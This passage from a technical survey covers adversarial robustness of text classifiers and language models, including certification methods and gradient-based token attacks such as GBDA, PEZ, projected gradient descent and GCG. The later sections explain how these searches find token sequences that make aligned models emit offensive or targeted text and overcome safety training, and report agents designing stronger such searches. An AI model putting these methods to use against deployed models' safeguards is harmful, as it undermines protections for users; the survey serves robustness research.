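| SST, GloVe | 0.007 | 0.646 | 37.4% | 0.054 |

On IMDB with GloVe, the published upper bound is more than 50 times the lower bound. Most of this gap comes from the way La Malfa and colleagues recorded failures. When the search found no successful swap for a word, they entered the full diameter. The search failed for 94.9% of the words, and

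0.051 × 0.055 + 0.949 × 1 ≈ 0.95,

which is almost exactly the published figure. The same calculation reproduces the other three rows. The published averages therefore mainly measure how often the search failed.

The diameter isn't a valid upper bound in these cases, because there is no adversarial example at that distance. It can even be smaller than the radius. With small Keras embeddings, La Malfa and colleagues proved lower bounds greater than the diameter for some IMDB texts, so replacing a single word could never change the prediction.

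For successful swaps alone, the average distance on IMDB with GloVe is 0.055, about three times the lower bound. The ratio is close to one with Keras and about 12 on AG News. These ratios measure looseness only roughly, because the lower bounds are averaged over all the words tested, while the swap distances are averaged only over words where the search succeeded, which are probably the least robust. Some gap would remain even with perfect methods, because the lower bounds also cover points that match no word, which a swap can't reach.

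La Malfa and colleagues have reservations about embedding distance. They consider it reasonable for embeddings learned with the task, where words of similar sentiment lie close together. In GloVe, words that appear in similar contexts lie close together, so "good" and "bad" can be neighbours. With many dimensions, they write, a single distance does not retain enough information to show how much a change matters. They also acknowledge that their filter checks grammar but not meaning. In one film review, the search replaced "many" with "worst" and the prediction became negative, which may well have been correct for the altered text.

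They also conclude that smaller embeddings make models more robust. On SST, the average lower bound, before division by the diameter, fell from 0.623 with five numbers per word to 0.023 with 100. But a smaller lower bound can mean a weaker proof, and distances in different embeddings are not directly comparable. Their search gives little support for the trend. On NEWS, a set of short news items, it found a successful swap for 34.0% of words with 50-number GloVe embeddings and 29.1% with 100-number ones.

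*Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) defines the radius by counting substituted words, which avoids the arbitrary scale of embeddings. It computes an upper bound with a search inspired by dynamic programming and a lower bound with a verifier.

### Certifying a smoothed model

Interval bounds work poorly on deep networks. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) could not obtain a usable result for BERT, because the intervals widen exponentially with depth. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) avoided the problem by certifying a different model built from BERT. This model makes many copies of a text, replacing each word with one drawn at random from a set of up to 100 related words. BERT classifies every copy, and the model outputs the most frequent class.

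The proof depends on how much these sets overlap and uses nothing about BERT except its outputs. Suppose an attacker swaps two words for synonyms, and the sets for the old and new words share 95% of their members for the first swap and 90% for the second. The random copies of the two texts can then be paired so that at least 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of the pairs are identical, so no class's share of the votes can change by more than 14.5 percentage points. If the leading class has 80% of the votes and the next has 20%, the lead of 60 points can shrink by at most 29, so the prediction cannot change.

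Ye and colleagues certified 87.35% of IMDB reviews against attacks allowed to change every word. They also ran TextFooler on ordinary BERT and reduced its accuracy from 91% to 20.1%. These results are compatible because the certificate covers the smoothed model, while the attack targeted ordinary BERT. An example that fools BERT directly may hardly affect the smoothed model's vote, so it gives no upper bound on that model's radius. The certificate likewise gives no lower bound for ordinary BERT.

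SAFER's certificate is also statistical, since Ye and colleagues estimate the vote shares from a sample. They can keep the chance of a false certificate small, for example at 1%. If the estimated vote shares are right, the certificate covers every permitted text, whereas PROVEN allows a small share of the changed inputs to be adversarial.

Choosing the size of the sets involves a trade-off. Larger sets overlap more, but the random replacements destroy more of the meaning. Ye and colleagues measured this with a convolutional network on IMDB:

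| Largest set size | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% |
| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% |
| 1,000 | 67.54% | 65.13% |

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) also chooses smoothing over interval bounds, because smoothing works with any architecture. *CluCERT* (2025) applies smoothing to language models by keeping a random selection of words. If it keeps five of 20 words and an attacker has changed two, the selection misses both with a probability of (15 × 14)/(20 × 19), or about 55%, and the model then gives the same answer for the original and changed texts. For the remaining cases, the proof assumes that the prediction is approximately independent of whether the selection includes a changed word. The certified number of changes is a strict lower bound only if this assumption holds, and it could be too high because an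 attacker would choose the words that most affect the prediction.

### Insertions, deletions and edit distance

Interval methods need inputs of a fixed length, so they can't handle inserted or deleted words. *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) extended smoothing to substitution, reordering, insertion and deletion, with a different kind of random noise for each. Its certified accuracy averaged 81.7% on recurrent networks and BERT.

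*CERT-ED* (2024) certifies robustness to edits by deleting tokens at random. Suppose it deletes each token with probability 0.9. If an attacker replaces r tokens, all r are deleted with probability 0.9ʳ, and in that case the original and edited texts are the same after deletion. If the vote shares are 80% and 20%, the lead is 60 points. Three replacements can reduce it by at most 2(1 − 0.9³), or about 54 points, so the prediction is safe. For four, the limit is about 69 points, so the prediction is no longer certified. Replacements are the worst case for this proof, so the certificate for three replacements covers any three edits.

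*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) gives certificates for edit distance without random sampling. Its method, LipsLev, computes a limit on how much a convolutional network's margin can change per inserted, deleted or replaced character. As in the first section, the margin divided by this limit is a lower bound on the radius, here rounded down to a whole number of edits. If one edit changes the margin by at most 1, a margin of 2.7 certifies two edits.

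They compared the certificates with Charmer, the character attack described in the previous section, and with enumeration. The table shows robust accuracy for three of their settings:

| Dataset | Edits | Attack | Exact | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 1 | 62.20% | 62.07% | 38.80% |
| AG News | 2 | 46.47% | Out of time | 13.93% |
| SST-2 | 1 | 48.81% | 48.78% | 14.57% |
| SST-2 | 2 | 30.70% | Out of time | 0.73% |
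| Fake-News | 1 | 92.00% | 92.00% | 91.33% |
| Fake-News | 2 | 79.33% | Out of time | 75.33% |

With one edit, the attack is almost exact, and nearly all of the gap comes from the proof. On AG News, vulnerable texts that the attack missed account for 0.13 percentage points of the gap, and robust texts that the proof failed to certify account for 23. With two edits, the split is unknown, because an AG News text can have up to 85,686 neighbours at one edit and therefore billions at two, too many to check. The small gap on Fake-News was measured on only 50 articles.

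LipsLev needs about a hundredth of a second or less per text, while enumeration on AG News takes 29 seconds in the setting shown. But the networks trained for certification are much less accurate. On SST-2, an ordinary network of the same design classified 87.2% of validation sentences correctly, and LipsLev could certify none of them. Training designed to limit the effect of each edit lowered accuracy to 66.6% and raised certified accuracy at one edit to 7.2%.

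The method does not yet cover transformers, the architecture behind BERT and current language models. An edit's effect on a transformer usually depends on how the edit changes the tokens. There is also no overall limit on how fast a standard transformer's output can change with its input.

### Tighter proofs for transformers

In a transformer, each word's representation draws on those of other words through a step called attention. The network multiplies pairs of values to score how relevant each word is, then uses softmax to turn the scores into weights. Both operations are hard to bound from above and below with linear functions.

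*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) improved the limits on the products. If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, then xy is at least 0 and also at least x + y − 1. The first limit is better when both values are small, but at x = y = 0.9 the product is 0.81 and the second limit is 0.8. An earlier verifier always used the first kind of limit. Liu and colleagues use α(x + y − 1), which is valid for any α between 0 and 1 because it is a weighted average of the two limits. An optimiser adjusts α separately for each product until the proof succeeds or stops improving.

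They tested the method on 1,400 tasks with sentiment classifiers, changing the embedding of one word each time. For one-layer models, the certified distances were about the same as the earlier verifier's. They were up to 3.6 times as large for six-layer models, and up to about 2.7 times as large for TinyBERT, a compact four-layer version of BERT. Since the new proofs are valid, the earlier lower bounds in those cases were too low by at least these factors. Comparing the two sets of lower bounds doesn't show how far the new ones fall below the radius.

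In *Vertex-Softmax*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) tightened the bounds on the softmax step. Suppose two scores each lie between 0 and 1. Either weight can reach about 0.73, but not both at once, because they add up to 1. If the next step computes twice the first weight plus the second, bounding each weight separately gives a maximum of 2.19, while the true maximum is 1.73. *Vertex-Softmax* proves that the extreme values always occur with every score at one end of its range, and that only a few such combinations need checking. The resulting bound is the tightest that the score ranges alone allow, so any further improvement has to use the relations between scores. The experiments were on image classifiers with attention, not on text.

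## 2021 to 2026: relaxed token choices and larger language models

The searches over word replacements avoided points between words, but most of them also gave up gradients. From 2018, researchers tried to follow gradients through such points and still end with real text. They used a continuous relaxation, which replaces the choice of a token at each position with a set of probabilities that can change smoothly.

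*Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) presented an early probabilistic framework for attacks on text classifiers. Its Greedy Attack method reduced the accuracy of character-based convolutional networks to that of random guessing by changing five characters. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) presented a relaxation for transformers that others have since used as a standard baseline.

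### A table of token probabilities

The gradient-based distributional attack (GBDA) searches for a probability distribution over texts. For a text of n tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, it keeps an n × V table of numbers, with one row for each position in the text and one column for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns each row into probabilities. If a row's probabilities are 0.7 for "film" and 0.3 for "movie", a text sampled from the table has "film" in that position 70% of the time.

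The attack needs a table whose texts the model usually misclassifies. It cannot compute a gradient through a random draw, because the loss jumps whenever the drawn token changes. Instead it gives the model a weighted average of embeddings, such as 0.7 times the embedding of "film" plus 0.3 times that of "movie". Before averaging, it adds noise to the table with a method called Gumbel-softmax:

share of token j = exp((θⱼ + gⱼ)/T) / Σₖ exp((θₖ + gₖ)/T).

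Here θⱼ is the token's entry in the table, gⱼ is a fresh random number from the Gumbel distribution, and T is a temperature. Each token's chance of having the highest θ + g equals its softmax probability. At a low temperature, nearly all the weight falls on the token with the highest sum, so the noisy mixture resembles a real draw. At a high temperature, the weight stays spread over many tokens.

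GBDA minimises the sum of three terms:

- the logit margin from the Carlini-Wagner attack, with κ set to 3, 5 or 10
- a fluency penalty, which is higher the less likely a separate language model finds the text
- a meaning penalty based on BERTScore, which matches each token of the original with the most similar token of the changed text

Every entry in the table starts at zero except those for the original tokens, which start at 12 or 15. With a vocabulary of about 30,000, these values give each original token a probability of 84% or 99%, respectively. The optimization then runs for 100 Adam steps, each averaging over ten noisy mixtures.

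To find a real text, the attack then draws up to 100 texts from the table and runs the model on each until one is misclassified. Guo and colleagues note that some draws are not adversarial even after a successful minimisation, because the attack minimised the loss on mixtures rather than on real texts. Only a drawn text that the model misclassifies gives an upper bound on r_text, the distance to the nearest real text with a different prediction.

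The drawn tokens can also change when they are joined into text and the model splits that text into tokens again. If the attack picks "jui" and "cy", the text reads "juicy", but the model may split that word into "juic" and "y", which is a different input. Guo and colleagues found such changes in about 2% of tokens and measured all their results after splitting the texts again.

These are the accuracies before and after the attack on 1,000 texts per dataset:

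| Dataset | GPT-2 before | GPT-2 after | BERT before | BERT after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia articles | 99.2% | 5.2% | 99.2% | 7.1% |
| AG News | 94.8% | 6.6% | 95.1% | 2.5% |
| Yelp reviews | 97.8% | 2.9% | 97.3% | 4.7% |
| IMDB film reviews | 93.8% | 7.6% | 93.0% | 3.0% |

A table optimised on one model can also produce adversarial examples for another. Guo and colleagues optimised tables on GPT-2 and tested up to 1,000 texts sampled from each table on BERT, which reduced BERT's accuracy on AG News to 8.8%. The bounds are valid for BERT because BERT itself misclassified the texts, even though the search never used BERT's gradients.

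GBDA sets no limit on the number of changed tokens, so none of these figures is a point on a robust-accuracy curve. Its penalties discourage changes of meaning but do not rule them out. In one example, from a task of judging whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, the attack changed "There is no assigned value" to "There is varying assigned value". The model's answer changed from contradiction to entailment, which may well be right for the new sentence. Such a text gives an upper bound on r_text, but it bounds r_rules only if it also satisfies the rules on meaning that define that radius.

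### A mixture that works when no token does

An optimiser can reduce the loss of a mixture without getting any closer to an adversarial text. Suppose that a model reads a single token, that the vocabulary has two tokens with embeddings −1 and +1, and that the prediction changes only between −0.3 and 0.3. A mixture of 55% of the first token and 45% of the second lies at

0.55 × (−1) + 0.45 × 1 = −0.1,

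so it changes the prediction. Choosing the heavier token gives −1, and drawing at random gives −1 or +1. Neither changes the prediction, so no number of draws will produce an adversarial text.

If the original token is the one at −1, r_point is 0.7 and r_text is infinite. The mixture, at a distance of 0.9, gives an upper bound on r_point but no bound on r_text.

The problem arises because the margin is not a linear function of the embedding. The margin here is |x| − 0.3, which is −0.2 for the mixture and 0.7 for both tokens. If it were linear, the mixture's margin would be the average of its tokens' margins, so it could be negative only if at least one token's margin was negative.

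Gumbel noise can expose a false solution like this one if the temperature is low enough. With probabilities of 55% and 45%, more than 99% of noisy mixtures lie between −0.3 and 0.3 at T = 10, so the attack appears to have succeeded. That share falls to about 30% at T = 1 and 3% at T = 0.1. Most samples then give a high loss, as real tokens would.

### Gradients near a definite choice

Keeping the probabilities close to a definite choice would also reduce the error, but it weakens the gradient. Let p_b be the share of token b, e_b its embedding, ē the embedding of the whole mixture, and ∇J the gradient of the loss with respect to that embedding. Leaving out the noise and with T = 1, the chain rule gives the derivative of the loss with respect to b's entry in the table as

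p_b · (e_b − ē) · ∇J.

When nearly all the weight is on the original token a, ē is almost equal to e_a, so the expression is approximately HotFlip's estimate of the effect of replacing a with b, multiplied by b's share. If a's entry is 15 and the other 30,000 or so are zero, that share is about three in ten million. The gradient still points towards promising tokens, but its magnitude is close to zero.

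Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, had this problem with a classifier of financial news. They set the original token's entry to 20, which gave that token a share of 99.994%, and found the derivatives of the softmax "vanishingly small". They had to lower the entry to 10 to test how well gradients predicted the model's response. This reduced the token's share to about 42%, so the starting point was no longer close to a real text.

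Defensive distillation had caused a similar problem in the output softmax. GBDA still works partly because Adam rescales small gradients, which would hardly move the entries under plain gradient descent. With GBDA's settings, each entry can move by about 0.3 per step, so two entries that are 15 apart can meet in about 25 steps if the gradient keeps moving them toward each other.

### PEZ

Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023) used no mixtures in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*. They wanted to find short texts that make an image generator reproduce a given picture, without the damage from rounding at the end or the stalling from rounding after every step.

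PEZ, the method of Wen and colleagues, keeps a continuous point but runs the model only on real tokens. At each step it finds the tokens nearest to the point, computes the gradient at those tokens, and applies it to the continuous point. Small steps therefore add up even while the nearest tokens stay the same. Wen and colleagues took the idea from methods for training networks whose weights can have only a few values.

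The four-word example from the section on the first text attacks shows the difference. The original word is at (0, 0), and the prediction changes when the first coordinate reaches 0.5. With steps of 0.1, rounding after every step always returns the search to (0, 0). PEZ's continuous point keeps moving, and its nearest word becomes A after four steps and C after 16. C changes the prediction, so PEZ finds a real adversarial example at a distance of 2.0. It misses B, which is closer at 1.5, because B is never the nearest word along this path.

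With the tokens at −1 and +1, PEZ swings around zero because the gradient at each token pushes the point towards the other. It correctly finds nothing, and it never counts a mixture as a success. Such a search can pass through good texts and leave them again, so *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* describes keeping the best-scoring prompt from a run of 3,000 steps.

 The score in that 2024 comparison of optimisers was the similarity between the embedding of the text and the embedding of the picture.

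### Projected gradient descent over mixtures

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, returned to mixtures but dropped the softmax. Their attack varies the shares themselves, which must not be negative and must add up to 1 at each position. It repeats four steps:

1. Move the shares along the gradient.
2. Project them back to the nearest valid shares.
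3. Push each mixture towards a more definite choice.
4. Take the token with the largest share at each position, run the model on the resulting text, and keep the text if it is the best so far.

Suppose the first step turns three shares into 0.8, 0.4 and −0.1. The projection subtracts the same amount from each and replaces negative results with zero. Subtracting 0.1 gives 0.7, 0.3 and 0, which add up to 1. The projection rules tokens out by setting their shares to exactly zero. In one run, it narrowed the choice from about 65,000 tokens per position to about ten.

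The third step uses the Gini index, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares and is zero for a definite choice. For 0.7 and 0.3 it is 0.42. If the target is 0.32, the step stretches the shares away from an even split to 0.8 and 0.2. (The published pseudocode applies this step under the opposite condition, apparently by mistake.)

Geisler and colleagues tested their projected gradient descent attack on language models that write text. These models are also classifiers, since they repeatedly choose the next token from a vocabulary. A targeted attack tries to make the model choose a particular sequence of tokens. They compared their attack with GBDA and with GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), which uses gradients to shortlist token swaps and then runs the model on them. After 60 seconds per case on Vicuna, an open language model, projected gradient descent had succeeded in 87% of cases,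 GCG in 83% and GBDA in 40%.

Geisler and colleagues conclude that the choice of relaxation accounts for most of the gain over GBDA. One likely reason is that, without a softmax, the gradients of the shares do not fade near a definite choice. Pushing the mixtures towards definite choices made a smaller difference, about the size of the statistical error. The comparison with GCG somewhat favoured the new method, because they tuned their method with 128 trials on the same model and ran 25 cases in parallel. They also found that the attack sometimes needed many steps to improve its best real text, and that real texts were much harder to find than mixtures.

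### A test on GPT-2 with known solutions

In 2023 it was unclear whether text attacks failed on large language models because the models were robust or because the attacks were weak. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tried to make three models produce offensive words by adding up to 30 tokens after a user's question. They used GBDA and a swap method called ARCA, which generalises HotFlip. ARCA succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2 but 8% on Vicuna, which had been trained against harmful output. GBDA succeeded 16% of the time on GPT-2 and 1% on Vicuna.

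To find out what such failures mean, they built cases in which a solution certainly existed. This is the planted-example idea of Zimmermann and colleagues, except that nobody had to alter the model:

1. Take a passage from Wikipedia after which GPT-2 nearly always predicts the same token. After "Barack", for instance, it predicts "Obama".
2. Put many different token sequences in front of the passage, either every sequence of a given length or a random million, and record the next token each time.
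3. Choose a very rare outcome as the target, one with a probability of about one in a million. The opening "The first name [", for example, would probably make the model close the bracket after "Barack".
4. Run the attack, and pass it if it finds any sequence that produces the target.

The attacker controlled between 2 and 20 tokens. Carlini and colleagues then repeated the test with more tokens than the known solution needed:

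| Tokens allowed, compared with the known solution | ARCA passed | GBDA passed |
|---|---|---|
| The same number | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

With enough computation, random guessing would have done better. If one sequence in a million works, there is about a 63% chance that a million new random sequences include at least one that works.

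So at that date, a failed text attack was almost no evidence of robustness. If 100 targets all had solutions and an attack found 11% of them, it would fail 89 times, almost as often as ARCA failed on Vicuna (92 times per 100). The pass rates cannot be used to correct the Vicuna results, because they come from a different model, GPT-2, and from targets chosen to be rare. But Carlini and colleagues expected GPT-2 to be easier to attack than Vicuna.

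Carlini and colleagues also attacked models that accept both pictures and text. Changing the picture with projected gradient descent succeeded every time. A picture enters such a model as a series of embeddings that need not match any token, so this result shows that embedding space contains points with the desired effect. They took it as a reason to expect that texts with the same effect exist too, but it is only suggestive, because a small r_point is compatible with an infinite r_text, as the two-token example shows. GCG provided stronger evidence the same year by finding real texts that overcame models' safety training.

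A failed search can support a claim of robustness if the texts it tried cover the neighbourhood densely enough. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove a version of this for a linear approximation of the model. The number of texts required grows exponentially with the number of independent directions in which a text can vary. With 32 directions, as in their main experiments, halving the spacing between texts requires about four billion times as many texts. They recommend reporting a failed attack together with the search that produced it.

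### Fourteen optimisers with equal computation

Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *TROPT*, compared 14 search methods on four open language models with 8 to 26 billion parameters. Each method had the same compute limit and tried to make the model begin its reply with a given text. Ben-Tov and Sharif ranked the methods in each run by the lowest loss reached, so a method that always won would have an average rank of 1.

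| Method | How it chooses token swaps to test | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| PAL | Gradient, with modified sampling | About 3 |
| MAC | Gradient averaged over recent steps | About 3.5 |
| GCG | Gradient | About 4.5 |
| RAL | Random numbers in place of the gradient | About 5 |

GBDA, PEZ and searches that build a text token by token did worse than most of the other methods, although some of those searches stopped long before the limit. Basic HotFlip came last. The order was similar when Ben-Tov and Sharif ranked by success instead of loss, and when they repeated the comparison on document search models.

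RAL is a version of PAL that proposes swaps at random instead of using gradients, but it still runs the model on each candidate and keeps the best. It roughly matched GCG, a standard method that uses gradients, as their average ranks differed by less than the 1.5 or so needed to distinguish them statistically. This fits the earlier finding that the swap with the best gradient estimate is seldom the best swap. Gradients still helped, since PAL ranked about two places above RAL. Small choices in how a method samples candidates seem to matter about as much as whether it uses gradients.

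The benchmark did not include the projected gradient descent method of Geisler and colleagues, so the poor results of GBDA and PEZ do not establish how well relaxations can perform. *Claudini* included it among 33 existing attacks, and there too the strongest was a variant of GCG.

### Search algorithms designed by agents

*Claudini* mainly examined whether AI agents could design better searches. In one experiment, each search had to find 15 tokens that make a model produce ten randomly chosen tokens. Random targets have no meaning to exploit, so the task tests the search alone. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 read the code and results of the existing methods, wrote a new method, tested it with a fixed amount of computation, and repeated this 100 times.

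For comparison, standard tuning software ran 100 trials on each of the 25 best existing methods. The agent beat the best tuned method on its sixth attempt and reached a loss about ten times lower by its 82nd. The advantage held on new targets and on models the agent had not used during development.

Most of the improvement came from combining parts of earlier methods and adjusting their settings. The few new ideas were mainly ways to escape when a search gets stuck. The same agent reached a loss of 2.12 when it started from GCG with internet access but without the library of methods, compared with 0.12 with the library. By the paper's definition of the loss, these correspond to probabilities of about 12% and 89% that the model produces the whole target.

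A solution should always exist in this task, because 15 tokens can hold the ten tokens and an instruction to repeat them. Only one agent, running GPT-5.5, discovered this. The existing methods therefore left a high loss on a problem with a known kind of solution, as ARCA and GBDA had in 2023. Any robustness estimate that relied on those methods could have been far too high.

### Why a low loss is not a short distance

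Most of these searches fix the number of tokens in advance and minimise a loss, so they do not look for the smallest change. If a search succeeds by inserting 20 tokens, the radius is at most 20 insertions. Lowering the loss further raises the model's confidence in the target output, much as a larger κ does in the Carlini-Wagner attack, but the bound stays at 20.

An evaluator could run the search again at other lengths. Suppose it succeeds with 20, ten and eight tokens but fails with seven and five. The upper bound is then eight, but the failures don't prove that one token wouldn't have been enough. The GPT-2 test gives an idea of how loose such bounds can be. In 69.4% of cases, ARCA found nothing even with ten times as many tokens as brute force had proved sufficient.

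GBDA could search for small changes more directly by adding the expected number of changed tokens to its loss, with a weight chosen by trial, as Carlini and Wagner did with distance. This number is the sum, over all positions, of 1 minus the original token's probability. If three original tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 1, the expected number is 0.1 + 0.8 + 0 = 0.9. The sum is linear in the probabilities, so the relaxation introduces no error into it. GBDA instead penalizes changes in meaning, and it stops at the first misclassified draw even if a later one would have changed fewer tokens.

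*Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (2022) is an exception. It also uses Gumbel-softmax, but it first selects the most vulnerable words and penalizes length and visual difference to keep the modifications small.
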